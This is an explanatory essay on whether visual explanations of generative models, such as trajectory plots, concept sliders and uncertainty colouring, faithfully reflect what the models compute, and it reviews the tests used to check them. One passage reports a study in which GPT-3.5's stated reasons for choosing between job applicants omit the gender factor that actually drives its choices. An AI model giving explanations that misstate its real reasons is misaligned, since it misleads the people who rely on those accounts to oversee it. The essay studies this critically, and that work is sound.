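# Visual Explanations of Generative Models: Are Trajectory Plots, Concept Vectors and Uncertainty Displays Faithful?

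## What do these tools show, and what does it mean for them to be faithful?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new data, such as an image or a paragraph of text, after training on many examples. Today's generative models are neural networks, which do arithmetic on long lists of numbers (vectors) that nobody can read directly. Visual explanations turn some of those numbers into pictures. Common kinds are plots of the path a sample takes as it becomes an image or a word, sliders and scores that stand for a human idea such as "smiling", and colouring that marks where the model is unsure. These pictures can look clear and still misrepresent the model.

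### How the models produce an image or a sentence

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, pairs two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder turns such a vector back into an image. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the design and called the short vector a code. The usual name now is latent vector, and the latent space is the space of all such vectors. Training pushes up the quantity

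$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image $x$ from its code $z$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's codes differ more from a standard bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that in a plain autoencoder, which has no such penalty, a code picked at random usually decodes to nothing meaningful. With the penalty, one can decode a random $z$ into a new image.

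The generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), has no encoder. A generator maps a random vector $z$ to an image $G(z)$. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each one is real. The two networks train against each other, and if the generator matched the data perfectly, the discriminator would output 0.5 for every image. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) adds that the generator need not be invertible, so a real photograph does not come with a latent vector, and someone has to search for one that reproduces it. Because VAEs and GANs both make an image in a single pass, a "path" through their latent space is usually one that a person has made by gradually changing $z$ from one face's vector to another's.

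Diffusion models take many steps, so they have a path of their own. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and adds noise $\epsilon$ to it:

$$x_i = \bar\alpha_i x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i^2}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step number $i$ grows. The network receives $x_i$ and estimates the noise. Generation runs in reverse, from pure noise. At each step, rearranging the equation above turns the noise estimate $\epsilon_\phi$ into an estimate of the finished image:

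$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_i - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i^2}\;\epsilon_\phi(x_i, i)}{\bar\alpha_i}.$$

This is the predicted clean image. In the standard procedure, the sampler mixes it with the current noisy state in fixed proportions and adds a little fresh noise to get $x_{i-1}$. Because training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average of all images compatible with the noisy state, $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_i]$. If a state fits a black cat and a white cat in the same pose equally well, the best prediction is a grey cat, even if no training image contains one.

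Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, runs this process on compressed representations of images instead of pixels. In the method from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), an autoencoder compresses images into a latent space, where the noising and denoising happen, and one pass through the decoder produces the final picture. The prompt is converted into a set of vectors that guide each denoising step.

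Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, give the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because the verb splits into "em" and "powers". The model replaces each token with a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is an activation. In the residual-stream view that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, adopt, every layer adds to a running vector $h$:

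$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts $h$ into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A sampler draws a token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The sampler's temperature setting changes the probabilities without changing anything inside the network. If three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring token has a probability of about 67% at the default temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2.

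Since each layer only adds to $h$, we can treat its successive values as a path. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes this path as running through the space of token vectors, and notes that a method called the logit lens can convert any point on it into token probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that the additive structure "ensures" that information survives from layer to layer. That seems too strong, since a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding its exact opposite.

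### The displays and the people who use them

A trajectory plot is a curve of dots. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), a web page that animates Stable Diffusion for newcomers, draws one dot for the latent vector at each refinement step. It plots one curve for a prompt that begins "a cute and adorable bunny" and ends "pixar character", and another for the same prompt without those last two words. The viewer watches the two curves grow and compares the finished rabbits. The extra words make the rabbit brighter and more cartoonish but don't change its pose.

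A concept display might show a portrait above a slider labelled "smile". Dragging the slider adds more of one fixed vector to the latent vector, and the model decodes a new portrait at each position. Another version scores an existing input by how far its activation points in the "smile" direction. In both versions, the label is a guess about what the direction does. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) automates the guess. It changes a latent variable in steps, decodes the results into a row of images, and asks a multimodal language model several times what changes along the row. If the answers disagree too much, it returns "No clear explanation". According to the paper, some latent variables have no meaning that a person could name.

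Uncertainty displays mostly use colour. In a chatbot's paragraph about a treaty, the year "1848" might be highlighted in orange because the model gave that token a low probability, while most words have a white background. For images, a heat map laid over the picture shows warm colours where several outputs for the same prompt differ. The bar chart of candidate next tokens in Transformer Explainer is a related but simpler display.

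Learners are the best-documented users of such tools. Diffusion Explainer had over 10,300 visitors when Lee and colleagues described it, and Cho and colleagues count more than 490,000 for Transformer Explainer. Artists and image editors use sliders in their work, and according to Zhu and colleagues, people mostly move latent variables to visualise and edit, and seldom to explain anything. The tools also bear on artists' complaints about how their work is used in generated images. *Interactive Visual Learning for Stable Diffusion* (2024) follows Troy, an invented newcomer, as he investigates how an artist's work contributed to such images. He concludes that nobody can tell from the images without also looking at the prompts.

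Model developers have more extensive tools. Cho and colleagues list systems that map attention across all layers, the logit lens family, and Circuit Tracer, which traces the interactions between components behind a particular behaviour. Auditors, who check a model that somebody else built, often have much less to work with. Huang, Weng and Yang (2025) note in *PXGen* that companies such as OpenAI and Google do not give outsiders access to the training phase, so an outside check has to work on the finished model. A misleading plot gives a learner a wrong idea about Stable Diffusion, but it can have much more serious consequences for an auditor.

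### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, objected that researchers kept confusing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They had language systems in mind, mostly ones that output a decision. For generators, it makes sense to widen the definition of faithfulness slightly to how well an explanation describes what the model computes or does.

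An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst kind, worse than one that nobody believes.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. The paper illustrates this with a system that highlights "important" words in the input, choosing random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and they will make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness,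 and neither is user approval. The 56 non-experts who tried Diffusion Explainer rated its trajectory plot 3.96 out of 5 for usefulness on average, which is a decent mark for a teaching aid but doesn't measure whether the curve has the right shape.

A trajectory plot's dots come from the model's own latent vectors, but the plot may still fail to explain the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers once assumed attention weights, which the model also computes, were inherently interpretable, and that later work cast doubt on this. The same assumption about trajectory plots needs to be checked.

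They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and by the pigeonhole principle the two will differ on some inputs. Every method therefore has counterexamples, and a yes-or-no standard would reject every method without showing which are good enough. The pigeonhole argument is slightly too strong, though, because losing information guarantees only that some different computations will get the same explanation, which makes it incomplete. An incomplete explanation becomes false when it is presented as more detailed than it is.

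Despite this quibble, Jacovi and Goldberg's practical proposal still holds. They suggest asking for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough. An "age" slider, for example, might work well on frontal portraits of adults but badly on toddlers in profile, and a careful label would include that limitation. They leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness and where to set the threshold, which surely depends on the user. A simplified picture of denoising can be faithful enough for a classroom but useless as evidence in a copyright case.

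### From the model to the reader

Between a model and somebody's belief about it there are two intermediate things, a number and a picture:

model → number computed from it → picture of the number → conclusion a person draws

Each arrow can fail while the other two hold.

An explanation can go wrong when a number is computed from the model, before anything is drawn. Suppose a developer computes a "smile" direction from smiling and non-smiling portraits, but the smiling portraits happen to be better lit, so the direction tracks brightness instead. Even if the bar on the screen shows the score exactly and the viewer reads it as labeled, the viewer ends up with a false belief because the score doesn't measure smiling.

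Lee and colleagues plot Stable Diffusion's latent vectors, which hold thousands of numbers, by reducing each to two with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours near. They varied UMAP's settings widely and saw no significant effect on the local structure. That is reassuring about neighbours, but it doesn't guarantee that long distances are accurate. Two dots at opposite edges of the plot may represent vectors that are not especially far apart, so the gap a viewer sees on the screen may not reflect the distance between the vectors.

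Readers can draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate display. Suppose a language model continues "She sat down on the" with "sofa" at 48% and "couch" at 47%, and the display shades "sofa" orange for low probability. The number and colour are both correct, but a reader may conclude that the model is unsure what she sat on, when nearly all the probability is split between two synonyms. Expertise may not prevent such mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study in which even experts trusted explanations too readily. The name people give to a control can also mislead. Cho and colleagues note that people often describe temperature as a "creativity" setting, when it only sharpens or flattens the probabilities.

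### Why a generator is harder to explain than a classifier

Most of the older work on explaining neural networks deals with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Huang and colleagues call explanation research for generative models "relatively scarce", and Zhu and colleagues say that interpreting these models' latent variables "remains underexplored". Both papers introduce a new method, and neither supports its remark with a count of studies, so they may overstate the gap. Their remarks also fit image generators better than language models, for which Cho and colleagues describe a large body of expert tools.

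A classifier gives a single score for "cat", and we can explain that score by finding which pixels raise it or by covering part of the image to see whether it drops. We can also measure the classifier's accuracy against correct labels. A generated image has no single score to explain. It has perhaps a million pixels, and "why did the model produce this?" could be a question about the pose, the lighting or the choice of a rabbit over a hare. Someone has to pick an aspect and define a number to measure it before trying to explain it.

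Language models partly avoid this problem because each next-token step is a classification over the vocabulary. Ferrando and colleagues describe methods that compute how sensitive one predicted token's score is to each word of the input. For a 200-token answer, this gives 200 separate explanations, none of which explains why the answer contains the argument it does.

Without an agreed score, different measures can give conflicting results, as an experiment by Huang and colleagues shows. They trained a VAE only on 4,000 handwritten zeros, then ran about 56,000 other digits through it, mostly ones to nines. They measured how well each digit fit the model in two ways: how close its code was to the bell-shaped distribution from which the model samples, and how closely the decoded image matched the original, pixel by pixel. Some digits had codes in the usual region but looked like zeros when decoded.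 The paper calls this "model delusion", though the measurements show only a typical code and a poor copy. Some ones had codes far from the usual region but came out nearly intact, perhaps partly because a handwritten one has so little ink that its pixel error is small almost regardless of how well it is copied. A display would therefore mark the first group as familiar to the model if it used the codes, but the second if it used the pixels.

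## How can the faithfulness of a visual explanation be tested?

No record exists, in human terms, of why a model produced a particular image or sentence, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. They can compare a visual explanation with one made from an untrained model, alter whatever the explanation marks as important, repeat the procedure under slightly different conditions, or check whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Much of this work began with image classifiers, but the tests also work for generators once researchers choose a quantity to measure, such as the probability of a word or the brightness of a face.

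### Comparing with a model that has learned nothing

A picture of what a model has learned should look different for a model that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which colour the pixels of an image by how much they supposedly matter to a classifier's decision. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a tiny model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights always give a new map. Other methods modify the gradient to get cleaner pictures, and it is less obvious that their maps still depend on the weights.

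The first test used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Adebayo and colleagues computed saliency maps, replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, and recomputed the maps. They continued in 17 stages until the entire network was random. The maps from gradients and GradCAM changed. GradCAM draws a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced practically the same maps throughout.

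For the second test, they shuffled the labels of a set of handwritten digits and trained a network until it got over 95% of the training examples right. The network could only have memorised the labels, and its accuracy on new digits was no better than chance. Guided Backprop still marked most of each digit as relevant, which would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

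The likely reason is that these maps mostly show edges. An edge detector, an image filter that involves no model, produces very similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same across plain sky but changes along the outline of a wing, so the outline shows up whatever the weights are.

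Integrated Gradients, which roughly multiplies the gradient by the input image, gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomising the weights, a viewer could still make out the bird, because multiplying an image by noise leaves much of the image visible. But when the calculation kept the signs of the values, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately. The values did depend on the weights, but a display that coloured pixels by magnitude alone would have hidden most of that dependence.

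Researchers still use the test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between its maps before and after randomisation, so larger changes score higher. But a method that output fresh random noise every time would score close to 1, the maximum.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a similar result for SSIM, the image-similarity measure that many of these tests use. It contains the factor

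$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Independent noise has zero covariance, so the similarity is tiny and the method passes. They suspect that some gradient methods do well partly because their maps are noisy.

The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and the 2026 checklist *Local Additive Feature Attribution* both describe passing the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. But a faithful map may fail the test when only part of the network is randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, a classifier with connections that skip around each layer, and found that its output scores often changed little, in which case a faithful map should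 change little too. Anyone running this test should therefore check that the model's output changed before treating an unchanged map as unfaithful. This defence is weaker for Guided Backprop, whose maps stayed similar even when the whole network was randomised.

The equivalent controls are a random walk for a trajectory plot, and a random direction or an untrained network for a concept vector.

### Changing what the picture marks

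The randomisation test can show that a picture has nothing to do with training, but testing whether the marked parts matter requires changing them. In a deletion test, the tester ranks an image's pixels by their importance on the map, then replaces them with something neutral, a few at a time from the top of the ranking, and records the classifier's score after each step. With a good map, the score drops quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first. The equivalent test for a concept vector is to ablate the direction (remove it from the activations) and measure how the output changes.

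Binder and colleagues replaced patches of images with blurred copies and found that Guided Backprop clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its ranking under randomisation. One possible explanation is that classifiers rely on edges, so a method that finds edges would pick out pixels that matter without depending much on what this particular classifier had learned.

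The results also depend on which replacement value counts as neutral. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 saliency methods with over 2,000 images, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement they used (black, the average colour, noise and so on). They show that this happens even in a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, which favours methods that multiply weight by input. Adding random noise $\xi$ instead changes the output by $w_i \xi$, which favours methods that report the weight alone. If $w = (3, 1)$ and $x = (0.1, 1)$, the second feature matters more when features are set to zero, but the first matters more when noise is added. Both tests are valid, but setting a feature to zero measures its contribution to the output, while adding noise measures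 how sensitive the output is to changes in it.

A deeper problem is that the altered image may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. If the score for "bird" falls after half the picture is turned grey, the bird may have been in that half, or the grey area may have confused the classifier. Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Insertion gave steadier rankings than deletion across 11 replacements, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range. For most replacements, the classifier confidently assigned a class even to an image consisting only of the replacement.

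The same thing happens inside networks. Suppose the activations for "smiling" and "raised cheeks" always rise together in a portrait generator. Removing only the first puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own, and it may produce a distorted face. That would be a large effect, but it wouldn't show that the generator normally uses the "smiling" direction to draw smiles. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless or "pernicious" (the paper's term), depending on how the network responds to those activations.

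*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which an intervention succeeded through a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the model's ordinary computation. Researchers disagree about how common this is. The paper also lists ways to reduce the problem. Instead of zeroing an activation, one can replace it with its value from another real input, choose the replacement that distorts the model least, or train a diffusion model on activations and use it to move altered ones back towards realistic values. These methods don't guarantee that the new combination of activations would ever occur.

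A small effect is also ambiguous. If two components carry the same information, removing one may change nothing because the other still supplies it, even though the model was using both.

### Varying what should not matter

A stability test repeats the procedure with a new random seed, a new sample of examples or different settings, and compares the results. If two batches of portraits produce quite different "smile" directions, the slider reflects the choice of batch as much as it reflects the model. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared UMAP settings for their trajectory plot.

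The tester has to decide in advance which changes shouldn't affect the explanation. In a faithful plot, a new seed for the plotting software shouldn't alter the shape of a trajectory, but a new seed for the diffusion model should, because the model then produces a different image by a different path.

Stability is useful mainly for catching bad explanations. It is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a method that ignores the model altogether is perfectly stable. An edge detector, for example, produces the same output for a given image whatever the seed or the model's weights. A "smile" direction that actually tracks brightness can also be consistent across batches.

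### Predicting the model's behaviour

A faithful explanation of a model should help people predict its behaviour. To test this, an experimenter could show one group an explanation and some examples of the model's behaviour, show a second group only the examples, and ask both groups what the model will do with new inputs. The second group is essential because people can make many correct predictions from common sense alone.

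*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) shows how an explanation can fail. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, descriptions of a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman applying for a nursing job, and asked who was more qualified. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits and skills in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Someone who believed its explanations would have expected it to keep choosing the 26-year-old.

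Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure that needs no human readers. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time. A concept's true effect is how much this changes the distribution of answers, and its claimed effect is how often the explanations cite it as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts. One weakness is that correlation ignores scale. If three concepts have true effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, explanations that cite them 1%, 2% and 3% of the time get a perfect score, even though they almost never mention any of them.

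If users can predict a model's behaviour well from an explanation, the explanation contains information about that behaviour, which may be all they need. It doesn't necessarily describe the mechanism, though. Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights, for instance, would help people predict when the model is right. When users predict badly, the explanation or their reading of it may be at fault, and user experiments have to separate these causes.

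### A faithfulness score for synthetic MRI scans

Some published faithfulness scores involve none of these tests. Dey and Saikia (2026), in *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images and tried to find out which training examples had shaped its synthetic scans. They used three kinds of prototype network. Such a network stores vectors that stand for typical patches of the training images, and compares them with patches of a new image. Each prototype $p_j$ gets a normalised influence score $\mathrm{NIS}_j(x)$ for a scan $x$, which is higher the more closely some patch of the scan resembles it. The faithfulness score is then

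$$F(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{NIS}_j(x)\,\mathrm{corr}(p_j, x),$$

where $m$ is the number of prototypes and the last term is the spatial correlation between a prototype and the matching region of the scan. The three networks scored 0.1534 (EPPNet), 0.1420 (ProtoPool) and 0.0965 (PPNet), and Dey and Saikia conclude that EPPNet gives the most reliable explanations of how the diffusion model generates images.

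I don't think the score can support that conclusion. It measures how much a finished scan looks like the prototypes, and nothing in the formula comes from inside the diffusion model. A real patient's scan with the same pixels would get the same score. The "influence" it measures is only similarity, and two breast scans can look alike without one having affected the other. Dey and Saikia report no ablation and no random control. A causal test would delete the training images behind the top prototypes, retrain the model, generate again from the same starting noise, and compare the change with the effect of deleting the same number of random images. This requires training the model several times, but Dey and Saikia trained theirs on consumer graphics cards, so it might well be feasible.

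The scores are also hard to interpret. The influence scores add up to 1 and no correlation exceeds 1, so $F$ cannot exceed $1/m$ for a network with $m$ prototypes. A score of 0.1534 therefore requires six prototypes or fewer. Dey and Saikia don't state how many prototypes each network had, and if the numbers differed, the ranking could partly reflect that.

### Do shared concepts drive a language model's answer?

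Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did test causation. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether this reasoning engages the same internal concepts as a direct answer, and whether those concepts drive the answer. They proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the model for a direct answer and record its activation at the answer position.
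2. Let it reason first, then record the activation at the same position.
3. Pass both activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes an activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature ideally stands for one concept.
4. List the features that are active both times, subtract their contribution from the direct-answer activation $r$ to get $r'$, and measure how far the probability of the model's answer $\hat y$ falls:

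$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P(\hat y \mid r').$$

The experiment used five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. It included only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

The overlap was usually high, but it poorly predicted the causal effect. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the two lists of feature strengths had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical proportions), yet removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by only 0.145 on average. For Qwen3-8B on the easier ARC-Easy science questions, the similarity was typically about 0.85 and the drop was 0.92. Within each set, a question with above-median similarity had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, compared with a base rate of 50%. A display of overlapping concepts would therefore look reassuring even when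 removing those concepts barely changed the answer's probability.

The causal measure needs its own controls, and these were better for some models than for others. As a control, Wang and colleagues removed random features that were active only in the direct answer. They describe the effects as close to 0, but the raw values go up to about 0.2. On OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, Qwen3-8B had about 50 shared features and about 50 direct-only ones, so the comparison is fair. Removing the shared features had an effect of 0.80, and removing the direct-only ones had an effect of 0.17. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B had on average 13.5 shared features and only 5.2 direct-only ones, too few for a sample of equal size. Removing the direct-only features still had more than half the effect of removing the shared ones (0.195 against 0.371).

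Some of the shared features were also generic. When Wang and colleagues left intact those active in more than 90% of the LogiQA questions, the effect for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.20 to 0.06, while the effect for both Qwen models didn't change. The finding that shared concepts drive the answer therefore looks much better supported for Qwen than for Llama.

The measure was fairly stable across autoencoders. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects found with a wider autoencoder and with a sparser one correlated above 0.8 with the original effects. The choice of layer mattered more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

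The ablation removes dozens of features at once, so it may put the model in a state it doesn't normally reach. Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the shared features. On average this restored 105% of the answer's probability, against 45% for random features. They suggest that the discarded features had been interfering with the answer, but the result could equally be a sign that the model was in an unnatural state.

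Wang and colleagues then compared $\Delta p$ with older measures on Llama-3.1-8B and LogiQA. The correlation was about 0.10 with tests that shorten or corrupt the written reasoning, and 0.25 with one that makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in a reasoning step. It was 0.30 with a measure of the discrepancy between the model's internal circuits and its written reasoning. They expected low correlations because the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. That may be right, but the correlations would also be low if some of the measures were bad. The 0.30 is also odd, because a large discrepancy is supposed to mean low faithfulness. Unless they reversed the scale, the two measures tend to disagree about which cases are faithful.

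More correlations between measures won't settle which explanations are faithful, because none of the measures is known to be correct. It helps to test them on a model with deliberately planted mechanisms. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* does this for interventions by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on ordinary test prompts. Researchers then know which interventions give misleading results and can check whether a detector catches them. A detector that finds planted pathways could still miss those that arise in training.

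## How is a path through latent space turned into a plot?

Whoever makes a trajectory plot chooses which vectors to record while the model runs and how to reduce each one to a point in two dimensions. Either choice can change the curve completely, even when the model, the prompt and the finished image stay the same.

### What each dot stands for

To morph one face into another with a VAE or a GAN, a person usually takes their latent vectors $z_A$ and $z_B$ and decodes the points

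$$z(t) = (1-t)\,z_A + t\,z_B$$

as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The path is straight because the formula makes it straight, so its shape carries no information about the model. The row of decoded faces can be informative, but it also depends on the route. In 512 dimensions, a random vector from the standard bell-shaped distribution has a length of about 22.6, while the midpoint between two such vectors has a length of about 16. A generator trained on random vectors almost never receives one that short, so an odd face halfway along may be the fault of the route. Many people follow an arc instead, which keeps the length roughly constant.

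A diffusion model produces its own sequence of noisy states, each a mix $a\,x_0 + b\,\epsilon$ of image and noise. In the formula given earlier, $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Many newer models use flow matching, where $a = 1-\tau$ and $b = \tau$, with $\tau$ falling from 1 to 0 during generation. If image and noise have equal variance, the image accounts for only about 6% of the state's variance at $\tau = 0.8$ ($0.04/0.68$), so decoding that state gives a picture of static.

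For this reason, many displays use the predicted clean image. A flow-matching network estimates the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, and subtracting $\tau v$ from the noisy state gives an estimate of $x_0$. The sampler never visits this point. With a deterministic sampler, it is where the path would end if the network's noise estimate stayed the same for all remaining steps.

A designer can also decode the states into images, pass the images through a separate network such as a classifier, and plot that network's vectors. To plot a language model's written reasoning, a designer must first describe each stage numerically, such as by an activation or the probabilities of the possible answers.

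### Why the predicted clean image is an average

A single pixel is enough to see where averages like the grey cat mentioned earlier come from. Suppose its finished value is either +1 or −1, with equal odds, and the network has to give a single number $g$. Its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(1-g)^2 + \tfrac12(-1-g)^2 = 1 + g^2,$$

which is smallest at $g = 0$. The same thing happens with any set of possible outcomes, because the expected squared error splits into two parts:

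$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_0-g)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(x_0 \mid x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x]-g\big)^2.$$

The first part does not depend on $g$, and the second part is zero when $g$ equals the average. The same is true for each pixel of an image. It is also true for networks that predict noise or velocity, because for a given noisy state the clean image is that prediction multiplied by a constant and shifted.

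The noisy state usually gives some clue about the outcome. Let the truth be +1 or −1 with equal odds, and let $x$ be the truth plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of +1 against −1 are

$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2s^2}} = e^{2x/s^2},$$

and the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{s^2}\right).$$

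At $x = 0$ the best prediction is 0, although no real sample has that value. At $x = 0.5$ the prediction rises from 0.12 to 0.46 to 0.96 as the noise variance falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25. A display of these predictions would show a pixel changing smoothly from grey to white, but a prediction of 0.46 means that white has a probability of 73%, not that the pixel is partway to becoming white.

This matters for interpreting pictures from the middle of a run. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) decoded the clean images predicted by SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, for a prompt asking for a dog and a cat on a sofa. A cat's face was visible partway through, but the finished picture had only a dog. They describe this as the model changing its mind, but the cat's face may have belonged to one of several pictures that were still possible. In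 the example above, a prediction of 0.5 means that +1 has a probability of 75%. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, about one in four runs with that prediction should end at −1, without any decision having been reversed.

The averaging argument covers only the network's raw prediction. Most text-to-image systems compute one prediction without the prompt, $\hat u$, and one with it, $\hat c$, and then exaggerate the difference:

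$$\hat x_0 = \hat u + w\,(\hat c - \hat u).$$

The guidance scale $w$ is often around 7. If $\hat u = 0$, $\hat c = 0.2$ and $w = 7.5$, the guided prediction is 1.5, which is larger than either real value. Guided predictions can therefore look much more definite than the network's own estimate, so a display should indicate which of the two it decodes.

Predicted clean images can still suggest good experiments. Gandikota and Bau compared SDXL with distilled versions, which are trained to work in a few steps and tend to give similar pictures for the same prompt. SDXL needed about 30% of its steps before its predictions roughly matched the final image's composition, while the distilled models needed one step. This suggested that the first step determines much of the variety. To test this, they ran SDXL for the first step and a distilled model for the remaining three. The hybrid's FID, a measure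 of the gap between generated and real images where lower is better, was 10.79, compared with 15.52 for the distilled model and 12.74 for SDXL. FID depends on image quality as well as variety, so it isn't a clean measure of variety. But changing the process and observing the effect gives much stronger evidence than the pictures that prompted the idea.

### Overlapping answers in a video model

In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used predicted clean frames to study video models that solve visual puzzles. A diffusion video model refines all its frames together, so they looked at how the whole video changed from one denoising step to the next. Earlier work had instead proposed that such a model reasons frame by frame. Wang and colleagues mainly studied VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan2.2 with extra training on reasoning tasks.

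Early predictions often contained several answers at once. A robot in a maze took both the upper and the lower route, a winning move in noughts and crosses appeared in more than one cell, and copies of an L-shaped object overlapped at many angles. Later steps left only one answer. Multiple answers overlapped in this way in 72% of 200 examples inspected by hand. The others were mostly simpler tasks in which the model went straight to a solution.

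Wang and colleagues compare this to a breadth-first search, in which a program explores many routes in parallel and discards the bad ones. They argue that it goes beyond ordinary ambiguity because the overlapping candidates are coherent and fit the task, unlike blur or ghosting, and because the model with reasoning training showed more distinct candidates than general video models did.

Neither reason rules out averaging. An average of several coherent answers is an overlay of coherent answers. If a ball could end up on the left or the right, the best prediction contains two half-bright balls, just as the best prediction for an uncertain pixel is 0. The difference between the models would also be expected without any search. A general video model may allow for so many vague outcomes that their average is a blur, while a model trained on puzzles has narrowed them down to a few legal moves.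 The overlay doesn't show that the model compares the candidates, though the narrowing may well count as reasoning.

One could test this by taking a single intermediate state, finishing the video a hundred times with fresh noise, and averaging the results. If the average looks like the clean frames the model predicts directly from that state, the faint extra routes are outcomes that were still possible at that point.

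The paper also tests the effect of adding random noise during the process. Replacing every frame's latent with noise at one step cut the model's benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame's latent at every step lowered the score much less. The second result is good evidence against frame-by-frame reasoning, in which a ruined frame should derail the frames after it. The first is weaker evidence for reasoning along the steps. Each step passes only the latent to the next, so replacing it with noise deletes all the work done so far, and the score would be expected to collapse under almost any theory of the model.

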